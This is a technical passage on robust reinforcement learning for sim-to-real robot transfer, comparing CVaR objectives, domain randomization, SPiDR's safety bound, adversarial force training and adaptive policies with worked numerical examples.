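Policy A, the fast gait, returns 100 on eight of ten equally likely friction values and 40 and 20 on the other two, so its CVaR at ε = 0.2 is 30. Nine of the ten values give at least 30, but a robot with the tenth friction value gets 20.

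For a single robot, 1 − ε is only the engineer's degree of belief, so CVaR is not a guaranteed lower bound on the robot's expected return, even if the robot lies inside the support. Only the worst-case expected return over the support is guaranteed. A single episode can still fall below either value, because both are calculated from expected returns. The engineer should measure CVaR on newly drawn simulators, because the policy's score on its training simulators is biased upwards.

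In its dual form, CVaR is the lowest average return an adversary can produce by multiplying the probabilities in P by up to 1/ε. For policy A at ε = 0.2, the factor can be at most 5, so the adversary raises the probability of each of the two worst friction values from 0.1 to 0.5, and the average return is again 30. A friction value with zero probability in P stays at zero, whatever the factor.

If P is wrong by less than this limit, the guarantee on the average return still holds, but the guarantee on the chance of a low return weakens. Suppose no setting is more than three times as probable as the engineer assumed. At ε = 0.1, the chance of a return below the VaR can then be as high as 30 per cent, but the average return is still at or above the CVaR.

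*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extends the dual form to errors in the physics at each step. Its adversary multiplies the probability of each transition by a factor, and the product of the factors along any episode may not exceed 1/ε. The paper proves that the worst average the adversary can force equals the CVaR over single episodes, which EPOpt's algorithm in effect optimises. At ε = 0.1, the adversary can make one event ten times as likely, two events each about 3.2 times as likely, or 100 events each 2.3 per cent more likely. A wrong friction coefficient affects the motion at every step, so it can reach this limit quickly. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* proves a version in which one cap of 1/ε covers both the choice of model and chance within the episode. At ε = 0.1, an adversary that makes bad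 physics five times as likely can then at most double the probability of bad luck within the episode.

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a CVaR objective as a way to gain robustness to model misspecification, citing the same dual form. The objective gives this robustness when the simulator assigns the wrong probabilities to outcomes it can produce, but the adversary in the dual form cannot add outcomes that never occur in the simulator. In a physics engine without noise, it can reweight only the parameters, the starting states and the random part of the policy's actions.

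### Out-of-range values and missing effects

A robot can fall outside the ensemble because one of its parameters lies outside the range used in training. If the torso mass varies from 3 to 9 in training and the robot's is 12, the simulator could reproduce the robot, but training never samples that mass. Widening the range solves the problem.

The simulator may also leave out a physical effect. Gears have backlash, a small gap between the teeth, so a joint stays still for a moment when its motor reverses. If the simulator doesn't model backlash, no setting of its parameters will reproduce this pause, and the engineer has to change the simulator itself. Cha and colleagues give other examples, including motor torque that varies with a joint's position, and friction that varies with its speed. They add that some simulators don't allow changes to the softness of contacts during training.

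According to *SILO* (2026), a paper on cable-routing robots, even a perfect model of the robot's body would leave some mismatch, because the simulator's numerical solver leaves small errors and its motor controllers only partly match the real ones. Policies adapt to both during training. *SILO* therefore sends the robot the motion that the policy's actions produced in the simulator as the reference to follow, rather than the actions themselves.

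A single joint that has to return to a target position shows how differently these errors can behave. At each step, the policy sends a command of −k times the position error, and the joint moves by b times the command, so each step multiplies the position error by 1 − bk. The engineer doesn't know b, so she chooses the k with the best worst-case result across the simulators. If b ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, she gets k = 1, and the position error at least halves at every step. If b ranges from 0.5 to 2.5, she gets a more cautious policy, with k = 2/3.

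| Real joint | k = 1 (narrow range) | k = 2/3 (wide range) |
|---|---|---|
| b = 1.8 | error × 0.8 per step | error × 0.2 per step |
| b = 2.1 | error grows 10% per step | error × 0.4 per step |
| b = 1.2, commands arrive one step late | error grows about 10% per step | error × 0.89 per step |
| b = 1.2, motor ignores commands below 0.3 | stops within 0.3 of target | stops within 0.45 of target |

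The policy from the narrow range still works at b = 1.8, outside its range, because performance changes gradually with b. It fails once b exceeds 2. With the delay, each command responds to an old error, so the joint overshoots, and the size of the swings is multiplied by about √(bk) at each step. The wide range prevents this failure, even though none of its simulators has a delay, because it leads to a lower k, which also works for a delayed joint.

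The same lower k makes the result worse if the motor doesn't respond to small commands, because the policy stops moving the joint sooner. Nothing in the training indicates which of the two effects the real joint has. Similarly, in Treede's simulation of a ball on a plate, caution made the ball stop further from the centre when rolling friction was high.

### The hopper with a fixed torso mass

Rajeswaran and colleagues tested whether EPOpt could handle an error that the ensemble did not cover. They fixed the hopper's torso mass at 6 during training, while friction, joint damping and armature (the inertia of the joints) varied as before. They then tested the ε = 0.1 policy at other torso masses. It worked over a broad range of them, but less well than a policy trained with varied torso masses.

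The paper describes the torso mass in this test as an unmodelled effect, but the simulator does model torso mass, and training simply fixed it at one value. The test therefore covers an out-of-range parameter value, not an effect missing from the simulator, such as backlash. The paper compares this policy with one trained on a single simulator, but not with one trained on the same ensemble at ε = 1, so the tolerance may come from the ensemble alone.

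One reason for such tolerance is that different parameters can have similar effects. Cha and colleagues show that changing a simulator's parameters is equivalent to leaving them alone and adding an extra torque to each joint:

extra torque = ΔA − (ΔM · q̈ + ΔC + ΔG + ΔF).

Here ΔA is the change in the motor's output, ΔM the change in inertia, q̈ the joints' acceleration, and ΔC, ΔG and ΔF the changes in velocity-dependent, gravity and contact forces. (Their printed equation subtracts ΔA, but rearranging the equations of motion gives a plus sign.)

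A heavier torso resists acceleration and takes more torque to hold up. Greater armature also resists acceleration, so the policy had trained against something like the first effect, but none of the three varied parameters resembles the extra weight. This could explain why the policy tolerated other masses but did less well than one trained on them, though Rajeswaran and colleagues did not test the explanation.

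According to Cha and colleagues, domain randomization succeeds only if varying the simulator's parameters can produce the same extra torque that separates the simulator from the robot. The fixed-mass test suggests that this condition is too strict. Aljalbout and colleagues also note that transfer does not require an exact simulator if the policy can withstand the differences. The policy may never enter the states where the differences matter, or it may correct their effects.

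*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) reported that policies for pushing an object adapted to physics that differed significantly from the training physics. These policies had memory, so they could respond to how the object had moved so far, whereas EPOpt's network receives only the current state. In the real-robot trial by Lowrey and colleagues, an ensemble made up for a wrong cylinder mass, but the true mass lay inside the ensemble's support, so the trial is not evidence of transfer outside the ensemble.

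### SPiDR's counterexample and bound

As and colleagues prove that ordinary domain randomization can produce an unsafe policy even when every simulator is almost right. In their example, a robot chooses once between two actions, which I call bold and careful in the table below. It then stays permanently in either a risky state, with a reward of 1 and a safety cost of 1 at every step, or a safe state with neither. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total cost of ending up in the risky state is 9. The safety budget is 5.4, and the simulators' probabilities are wrong by 0.1.

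| Action | Chance of risky state, simulators | Chance of risky state, robot | Cost in simulators | Cost on robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.6 | 0.7 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Careful | 0.5 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 5.4 |

Domain randomization chooses the bold action, which earns more reward and just meets the budget in simulation but exceeds it on the robot. A CVaR constraint over the simulators would not prevent this, because all the simulators in the example are identical, so the CVaR of their expected costs equals the average at every ε.

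As and colleagues then derive an upper bound on the real cost of a policy:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) · E[D].

D is the Wasserstein distance between the simulator's and the robot's possible next states, which measures how far one set of outcomes has to move to match the other. L is the most that the robot's expected future cost can change per unit of distance between states. D is averaged over the simulators and the states that the policy visits in them, with later states discounted.

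For the bold action, the risky and safe states are one unit apart and have future costs of 10 and 0, so L is 10. D is 0.1 at the start and zero afterwards, and the start has a weight of 0.1 in the average. The second term is therefore 90 × 0.01 = 0.9, and the bound is 6.3, which equals the real cost.

Unlike the CVaR guarantee, this bound holds even if the robot lies outside the support. But the engineer can't calculate it without knowing the robot's physics, which determine both D and L. SPiDR replaces the unknown term with a measure of how much simulators' predictions differ. At each step, it gives the same state and action to n simulators with different parameters and adds up the variances of the next state's components to get v. It then trains the policy with a safety cost of c + λv, where c is the original cost and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In tests on three tasks, eight simulators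 per step were enough to stay within the budget.

### When the simulators agree on the same mistake

Disagreement between simulators can't reveal an error that they all share. In the example with two actions, the simulators are identical, so v measures only the randomness of the outcome. Its value is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the bold action and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the careful one, so the bold action gets the smaller penalty even though it is unsafe.

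The penalty still raises both costs. If the policy must always take the same action, any λ above zero rules out the bold one, which was already at the limit, and the careful one passes as long as λ is at most 3.6. A slightly lower budget would have had the same effect. But SPiDR's policies can also choose between the actions at random. With λ below 3.6, the best policy in simulation still takes the bold action some of the time and exceeds the budget on the real robot. No policy passes if λ is above 3.6.

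To handle shared errors, the theory of As and colleagues assumes that the robot's next-state probabilities lie within a distance κ of the ensemble's average. Their bound on D is the sum of a multiple of v, a multiple of κ, and terms that shrink as n grows. The κ term accounts for mismatch that v does not measure. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the robot can reach a next state to which the ensemble gives no probability. An effect missing from every simulator can therefore violate the assumption, and CVaR's reweighting cannot account for it either.

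They also assume that the predicted next states always have some minimum spread. Without this, simulators with the same error could make identical predictions, and the penalty would be zero. This could happen with the joint whose b is unknown. While b is uncertain, the simulators' predictions differ more for large commands, so the penalty favours small ones, which helps if the real joint has a delay. If the engineer then measures b precisely, the differences disappear but the delay remains. Training on the tail loses its accidental protection in the same way when P becomes narrow.

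### A race car trained without tyre forces

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on six simulated tasks. In five of them, the test physics differed in parameters that training had held fixed, such as the length of a pole or the density of a robot's torso, much like the hopper's mass. In the sixth, a race car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They trained it with a simplified model that leaves out the forces between the tyres and the ground, then tested it with one that includes these forces and a more detailed motor.

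SPiDR met the safety limit on all six tasks, while ordinary domain randomization and training on a single simulator both exceeded it on every task. On the race car, SPiDR was the only method to meet the limit. The methods that failed included RAMU, which applies a risk measure at every step. The race car result is better evidence about effects missing from the simulator than the hopper test, because no parameter of the training model adds tyre forces. SPiDR also stayed within its safety limit on a real car.

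The penalty probably works here because the simulators disagree most where the missing forces matter. On a simulated cart-pole, As and colleagues found that disagreement generally rose with the size of the push on the cart and, for any given push, peaked when the pole was nearly upright, where small errors grow quickly. If the race-car simulators likewise disagree more at high speed, the penalty slows the car, which reduces the effect of the tyres. An effect that matters mainly during slow, gentle motion, such as a motor not responding to small commands, might not increase disagreement.

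On all six tasks, λv was large enough to cover the measured difference between training and test costs, though only barely for a walking humanoid. Because the engineer chooses λ, this is stronger evidence for the values of λ used than for v as a detector of errors.

Ordinary domain randomization still exceeded the safety limit after As and colleagues widened the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. They did not try a CVaR constraint on the wide range. Such a constraint would have concentrated on the cars with the highest costs, and if those were the fastest cars, it might have produced slower driving too.

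### Random forces and random physics

Random force injection also prepares a policy for unknown effects, by disturbing the simulated robot directly. The program keeps the parameters fixed and applies a new random force to each joint and object at every time step. The forces average to zero, and the engineer only has to choose how large they can be.

*Crossing the Gap* (Valassakis, Ding and Johns, 2020) compared this with parameter randomization on a real Sawyer arm. In separate tasks, the arm had to reach a point, push a puck to a target, and tilt a plate to slide a puck to a target. The table gives the number of successful runs for policies without memory, and the number of sliding runs in which the puck fell off the plate.

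| Training | Reaching (of 21) | Pushing (of 21) | Sliding (of 7) | Puck fell (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 4 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Random parameters | 13 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Random forces | 18 | 17 | 1 | 4 |
| Random forces, sensor noise and delay | 15 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

Random forces gave the most successes on every task. They were also much easier to set up, with 7 to 13 ranges to choose instead of 31 to 67 parameters, and hours of tuning instead of days. But the policy trained with random parameters succeeded in only 55 per cent of its simulated pushing runs, compared with 100 per cent for random forces, so some of its failures on the robot may reflect poor training rather than poor transfer. Valassakis and colleagues limited the tuning for each task, and they conclude that random forces do at least as well as random parameters under that limit. On the sliding task, the random-force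 policy was more aggressive and dropped the puck in four of the seven runs.

Independent random forces largely cancel out. Over 100 steps, pushes with a typical size of 1 add up to about 10, whereas a steady force of 1 missing from the simulator adds up to 100. The policy therefore learns to recover from small errors when trained with random forces, but these forces don't reproduce the effect of a joint that always sticks in the same position. They also change what CVaR would select, because with fixed parameters the worst tenth of the episodes would be those with the unluckiest forces and starting positions.

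At the start of each episode, Cha and colleagues draw random weights for a small neural network that converts the robot's state into an extra torque for each joint. The same state produces the same torque until the episode ends, so each network acts like an unknown piece of physics. The network has two hidden layers of 32 units, and a fixed limit caps its torques. They do not fit the networks to data from the robot. They report better robustness than existing methods on TOCABI, a 1.8-metre humanoid, both in simulation and on the real robot.

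An engineer could combine this with EPOpt by treating the network's weights as part of p. CVaR would then cover robots whose missing effects resemble those the random networks produce. But including an effect in the support is not enough if hardly any of the networks produce something like it. The tail might consist mostly of networks that apply large torques in awkward directions, and training on those could make the robot slow without preparing it for backlash.

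### Checking the robot against the ensemble

The engineer can also check for a mismatch before relying on the policy. *Physical AI* recommends sending identical commands to the simulator and the robot and comparing the responses. Signs of wrong physics include overshoot, sluggish tracking and unexpected slipping. Poor task performance is less informative because it may have a cause other than wrong physics. For example, the simulation may count an insertion as successful once the part reaches the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture.

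With an ensemble, the engineer can judge whether a difference between the robot and the simulators is too large to be chance. Suppose she replays the commands in 199 simulators drawn from P, including realistic sensor noise, and records how far a joint overshoots in each. If the robot were another draw from P, its overshoot would be the highest or lowest of the 200 in only 1 per cent of cases. If the robot's overshoot is that extreme, she can look for a parameter setting outside the range that reproduces its response. Finding one suggests that the range was wrong. If she finds none, the simulator may be missing a physical effect.

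The test's result depends on which commands are sent. A single command is enough to reveal the real joint's delay, because every simulated joint moves immediately. But a motor that ignores commands below 0.3 looks normal until it receives one that small. The test should therefore include the kinds of commands the policy will use, and passing it gives little information about other motions.

A robot that can fall is harder to test, because small differences between the simulated and real motions grow until the two no longer resemble each other. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a way to limit this, though for a different purpose. It trains a monitor to predict whether a humanoid can still stop safely from its current state. Each simulation starts from a state recorded on the real robot and then runs the stopping controller, so only the stopping motion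 depends on the simulator. Short replays from recorded states would help an engineer compare physics in the same way.

This monitor predicts whether the robot can stop but doesn't check whether the simulator is wrong, so it can overestimate the robot's ability to stop if the simulator lacks an effect that makes stopping harder. *Learning When to Stop* addresses the related problem of deciding when a policy that imitates an expert should stop because the physics may have changed. For a tail-trained policy, a mismatch warning is useful only while the robot can still respond safely. An arm can usually hold its position, but a humanoid may fall if its controller switches off mid-step.

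## When do other forms of caution or adaptation do better?

Most engineers who train on an ensemble maximise the average return, often with good reason. Others optimise for the worst case, train against an adversary, or train the policy to infer the physics as it runs.

### Why most practitioners keep the average

The average uses every simulated episode, has no ε to choose, and works with standard algorithms such as PPO. It is also the right quantity to maximise if an engineer trusts both P and her reward function.

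Averaging also produces some caution by itself, as the flat-footed steps of Mordatch and colleagues' humanoid suggested. Guo and colleagues derive the effect. For a single parameter with fitted value p̂ and error variance σ², their result is approximately

average of J(π, p) over the ensemble ≈ J(π, p̂) + ½ J″ σ²,

where J″ is the second derivative of the return with respect to the parameter at p̂. A policy that does well at p̂ but worse on both sides has a negative J″, so averaging lowers its score. For example, let z be the error in a friction coefficient, measured in standard deviations and normally distributed.

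| Gait | Return | Fitted simulator (z = 0) | Average | CVaR at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 − 15z² | 100 | 85 | 34.1 |
| Medium | 96 − 5z² | 96 | 91 | 74.0 |
| Slow | 90 − 2z² | 90 | 88 | 81.2 |

The fast gait scores best in the single simulator, the medium gait scores best on the ensemble average, and the slow gait scores best on CVaR. Averaging over the ensemble is therefore enough to reject the fast gait, which is the most fragile.

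The formula has no term for the slope. If the return rises linearly with friction, gains at higher friction cancel losses at lower friction, and the average stays the same however uncertain the friction is. CVaR falls as the uncertainty grows, so a tail objective gives up some average return to reduce sensitivity to the slope too.

Guo and colleagues tested averaging on the related problem of choosing reward weights for training a simulated robot. They compared a single fitted simulator with the average over 12 refitted ones. With 20 recorded episodes of a hopper, averaging raised the mean success score from 0.933 to 0.956 and the 10th percentile from 0.764 to 0.930. Gains with more data or another robot were mostly smaller. The percentiles are taken across repeated data sets, not different robots, and the test did not include CVaR.

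### The strict worst case

Worst-case training suits an engineer who can't justify any probabilities for the simulator parameters and can't accept failure at any setting in the support. It can also be easier to compute than CVaR. If an adversary can choose the physics separately for each state, the worst-case return satisfies a Bellman equation, so the policy can be trained on single recorded steps. The equation can be too pessimistic when a parameter such as friction has the same value in every state throughout an episode, because it may combine low friction in one state with high friction in another.

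The worst setting is hard to find. The lowest return in a batch of 240 random simulators represents roughly the worst 0.4 per cent of the distribution, and doubling the batch makes the objective stricter. If the return always rises or always falls with each parameter, the worst setting is at a corner of the parameter ranges. Four parameters have only 16 corners to check, but the 21 parameters of Muratore and colleagues' ball balancer would have more than two million.

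The worst setting can also change as the policy learns. A gait adjusted for a slippery floor may start to trip on a sticky one, and adjusting it for the sticky floor may make it slip again. CVaR at a small ε reduces this problem when its tail includes both kinds of floor.

### An adversary that pushes the robot

A few months after EPOpt, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method that needs no list of uncertain parameters. It argued that nobody can list every way a simulator might differ from reality, but that many of the differences act like extra forces. Higher friction, for example, acts like a force opposing motion.

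RARL, which Treede used on his ball-on-plate task, trains the policy in a single simulator while a second network, the adversary, applies forces at points the engineer chooses, such as the hopper's foot. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's. RARL improves the robot's policy for some iterations with the adversary fixed, then improves the adversary with the policy fixed, and repeats.

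RARL is only loosely connected to CVaR, although Pinto and colleagues present it as a way to optimise CVaR, with the adversary's maximum force in place of ε. CVaR averages over the worst fraction ε of the cases that P produces, whereas the adversary is trained to apply the most damaging force at every step, however unlikely. RARL is therefore closer to a worst-case method over all forces up to the limit, and there is no general way to convert a limit in newtons into a value of ε.

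Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL) trained 50 policies per task with standard masses and friction, then tested them with both changed. For most combinations of mass and friction, hopper and half-cheetah policies trained with RARL scored higher than those trained with TRPO alone. Under standard conditions, the best half-cheetah policy scored higher with RARL (5,444 against 5,093), and the best hopper policy scored slightly lower (3,590 against 3,614). All the tests were in simulation, and the comparison did not include EPOpt or ordinary domain randomization.

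The adversary's behaviour helps explain why applying forces can substitute for varying simulator parameters. When the hopper was on the ground, the adversary pushed it upward, which reduced the friction under its foot as a slippery floor would. The method suits cases where the robot will face real pushes or wind, or where the engineer doesn't know which parameters are wrong.

According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), RARL training can become unstable when the adversary learns faster than the robot's policy and its pushes become too aggressive. The paper proposes scoring the adversary by the robot's accumulated cost divided by the accumulated squared size of the pushes, so a strong push raises the score only if it adds enough to the robot's cost.

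*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) trains a group of adversaries and updates only the few that do the most damage. Updating all of them gave poor results, even against the worst adversary in the group. All of these methods use part of the simulation to train adversaries that never run on the robot.

### How memory removes the need to compromise

A cautious policy earns lower returns under easy physics because it has no information about which physics it faces. *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (Yu, Liu and Turk, 2018) distinguishes robust policies, which act without identifying the physics, from adaptive policies, which identify the physics from past observations and adjust their actions to it. EPOpt's policy is robust because its network receives only the current state. An adaptive policy may use a recurrent network, which carries information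 from one step to the next, or take the last few observations as input.

Suppose a robot must take ten strides on a floor that is slippery with probability 0.2 and has good grip otherwise. A long stride earns 10 points on a good floor and 3 on a slippery one, while a short stride earns 6 on either. Every stride starts from the same state, so a policy without memory can't tell the floors apart. At ε = 0.2, CVaR is the return on the slippery floor.

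| Policy | Good floor | Slippery floor (CVaR) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always long strides | 100 | 30 | 86 |
| Always short strides | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| One short stride, then the better length | 96 | 60 | 88.8 |

Of the two policies without memory, the one with long strides has the better average and the one with short strides has the better CVaR. The third policy has memory and uses its first stride to measure how far the foot slides. It has the highest average and matches the short-stride policy's CVaR, so the engineer no longer has to choose between the two objectives.

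If the robot can tell whether the floor is slippery only by taking a long stride, a policy that starts with one returns 100 on the good floor and 57 on the slippery one, for an average of 91.4. CVaR still favours short strides throughout, but they return only 3 points more on the slippery floor.

### What theory says about memory

The benefit of memory grows with episode length. Over 1,000 strides on the good floor, a robot that always takes short strides earns 4,000 points less than the best possible return, while the policy that starts with one short stride still loses only 4.

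Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove a general result of this kind. They compare the best possible return on the real robot with that of the policy that has the best average over M simulators, all equally likely. They assume the following:

- One of the M simulators reproduces the robot exactly.
- The policy can use the whole history of the episode, and training finds the best such policy.
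- In every simulator, some policy can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average, so no mistake is permanent.

With rewards of at most 1 per step and an episode of H steps, the loss is at most of order

D √(M³ H log(MH)).

The loss per step therefore approaches zero as the episode length H grows. If every pair of simulators also differs clearly in at least one situation, the total loss grows only as the cube of log H. The total loss of a policy without memory can grow in proportion to H.

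The bound is useful for its growth rate rather than its size. If we ignore the constant factor and set M = 100 and D = 10, the bound falls below the trivial limit of H only for episodes longer than about 2.6 billion steps.

Part of the bound comes from minimising the average loss. Suppose some policy loses at most C in every simulator. The policy with the lowest average loss then averages at most C, but all of its loss could fall in one of the M simulators, where it could reach MC. With infinitely many simulators, the factor M becomes one divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real robot. Minimising the largest loss over all simulators would avoid this factor.

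Chen and colleagues also give an example in which the policy with the best average misses a better action for a rare robot. One action earns ½ per step in every simulator. Another earns less than ¼ in all simulators but one, where it earns 1. With enough simulators, trying the second action even once lowers the average return, so the policy with the best average never tries it. CVaR leads to the same choice because the first action earns ½ even in the worst simulator. Ranking simulators by regret could lead to a different choice.

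The assumption that no mistake is permanent also matters. In another example from the same paper, a robot must choose one of M actions at the start and cannot go back. Only one action leads to any reward, and which one depends on the simulator, so memory doesn't help. CVaR doesn't help either, because the best the robot can do is choose at random, which has the same expected return in every simulator.

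### When the physics is unlike anything in training

Yu, Liu and Turk give two reasons why an adaptive policy can fail on physics unlike any in training. It may misidentify the physics, and it may have learned the wrong action even for the best possible estimate.

Yu and colleagues trained hopper policies in one simulator and tested them in another that calculates contacts differently. With five randomized parameters, neither the robust policy nor one that received the last ten observations transferred well, even with further training in the second simulator. A policy that takes the parameters as an input did transfer. They searched for the input that gave the highest return in the second simulator, rather than estimating the true parameter values. This method failed when only two parameters were randomized, possibly because the policy had not learned enough different ways of moving. The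 search also needs many steps on the target, up to 30,000 in one of these tests, and each poor input it tries risks a fall.

In *GRAM*, Queeney, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained a single policy to adapt when the physics is similar to what it saw in training and to act robustly when the physics is unfamiliar. They report strong results in both cases, in simulation and on a real four-legged robot.

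### A pushing test on a real arm

*Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (Iannotta, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary domain randomization with adaptive policies on a Franka Panda arm that had to push a box to within 3 cm of a target. Training varied the box's mass and its friction against the table and the pushing tool. A second version of the task also varied the box's centre of mass.

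The adaptive policies received a short list of numbers, called the context, which a recurrent network calculated from recent steps. This network was trained in one of three ways: to predict the true parameters, to help predict the next state, or to improve the policy directly. On the real robot, each policy ran five episodes on every combination of three table surfaces and four boxes, for a total of 60. Training was repeated three times for each method. The table gives the average success rates on the real robot.

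| Training of the context network | Centre of mass fixed | Centre of mass varied |
|---|---|---|
| No context (ordinary randomization) | 69% | 32% |
| Predict the true parameters | 71% | 33% |
| Help predict the next state | 78% | 48% |
| Improve the policy directly | 78% | 31% |

The paper's table clearly supports a benefit from context only for next-state prediction, although the summary claims one in every setting. The gain of 16 points for next-state prediction with a varied centre of mass has a standard error of about 6. In the last row, one of the three training runs failed even in simulation, while the best reached 63 per cent on the robot.

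Adaptation did not close the sim-to-real gap. When the centre of mass varied, the policy trained with next-state prediction succeeded in 78 per cent of simulated episodes and 48 per cent of real ones. The trial did not include a tail objective or a policy that was itself recurrent, so it doesn't show whether adaptation works better than caution.

In tests on a simulated pendulum, Iannotta and colleagues also varied how many recent steps the network used, and 10 usually worked slightly better than 30. They suggest that a policy with a longer window has to act for longer before it has enough data for a good estimate. A robot that can fail in its first few steps may do so before it has enough data, however the estimate is made.

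### Combining identification with CVaR

A robot can often identify some parameters quickly but not others. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an arm that must insert a peg of unknown size into one of two boxes. The nearer box accepts only small pegs, and the farther one accepts all sizes. After a few movements, the arm can learn how far each command moves it, but it can't learn the peg's size without trying to insert it.

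Their method, SIRSA, reduces the uncertainty where it can and applies CVaR to what is left:

1. The engineer supplies a range for each parameter at the start of the episode.
2. Several networks estimate the parameters from recent steps. The mean of their estimates becomes the centre of the new range, and their standard deviation becomes its width.
3. The policy receives the current state and the range, and chooses an action.
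4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the episode ends.

During training, SIRSA draws parameter settings from the current range, predicts the return for each with another network, and improves the policy on the settings with the lowest predictions. Like EPOpt, it starts by optimizing the average return. EPOpt discards whole episodes, but SIRSA doesn't need to because it ranks settings by their predicted expected returns.

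A simple navigation task supports this reasoning. A point had to travel around an obstacle, with either the point's speed or the obstacle's size unknown. When the speed was unknown, one step revealed it, and identification with the average objective beat a version of EPOpt that received the range as an input. When the size was unknown, the point could learn it only by hitting the obstacle, and EPOpt did better.

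They then compared the methods on harder simulated tasks. They drew 50 settings from each of 20 new ranges and recorded the lowest return in each range. The table gives averages over these ranges and ten training runs.

| Method | Half-cheetah | Peg insertion |
|---|---|---|
| EPOpt | 2,272 | 43.2 |
| EPOpt with the range as an input | 3,806 | 70.6 |
| Identification with the average objective | 3,774 | 73.7 |
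| SIRSA | 4,146 | 83.4 |

Original EPOpt had to cover every setting used in training, while the other methods were given a narrower range, which helps explain its low scores. The last two rows are the best test of CVaR because they differ only in the objective. CVaR scores 9.7 points higher on peg insertion (standard error about 6) and 372 higher on the half-cheetah (standard error about 340), but neither difference is conclusive. On a simulated four-legged robot, the methods performed too similarly to rank.

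SIRSA did best on peg insertion with an ε of 0.5, which is much less cautious than EPOpt's usual 0.1. When Xie and colleagues tested settings outside the initial range, SIRSA and identification with the average lost less performance than EPOpt with the range as an input, because their estimates could move outside that range. SIRSA measures uncertainty by how much its networks disagree, so, like SPiDR, it can miss an error that all its networks share.

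### When a tail objective adds something

Now suppose that, in the two-floor example, short strides reveal nothing about the floor, and the robot falls on its first long stride if the floor is slippery. The fall ends the episode with 3 points, so long strides return 3 on the slippery floor and 100 on the other. Short strides return 60 on either floor. Memory doesn't help because the robot can identify the slippery floor only by falling on it.

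If s is the probability of a slippery floor, long strides have an average return of 100 − 97s. Their CVaR at ε = 0.2 is 100 − 485s, for s up to 0.2. Short strides have the better average only when s is above 41 per cent, but they have the better CVaR when s is above 8 per cent and the better worst case whenever s is above zero. Using CVaR instead of the average therefore changes the choice of stride only when s is between 8 and 41 per cent.

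Within that range, the choice depends on how much harm an early failure does. At s = 0.2, long strides average 80.6, which is better than the 60 from short strides if a fall does no harm beyond the lost points. If a repair costs the equivalent of more than 103 points, subtracting that cost from the return after a fall makes the average favour short strides too. A tail objective is more useful when the engineer knows that a fall would do great harm but can't reliably quantify it.

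The distribution also has to be credible. If the engineer sets s to 5 per cent when 15 per cent of floors are slippery, CVaR at ε = 0.2 gives no protection. If she sets it to 15 per cent when only 1 per cent are slippery, the robot gives up 40 points on nearly every floor.

Finally, there must be no time to identify the physics safely. This is true of the simulated Fetch arm that slid a puck beyond its reach, because it usually had only one shot. A robot that walks for several minutes has more time to learn, if its first steps are safe. An engineer could also test one long stride with the robot in a harness before the episode begins, then choose the stride length to suit the actual floor.
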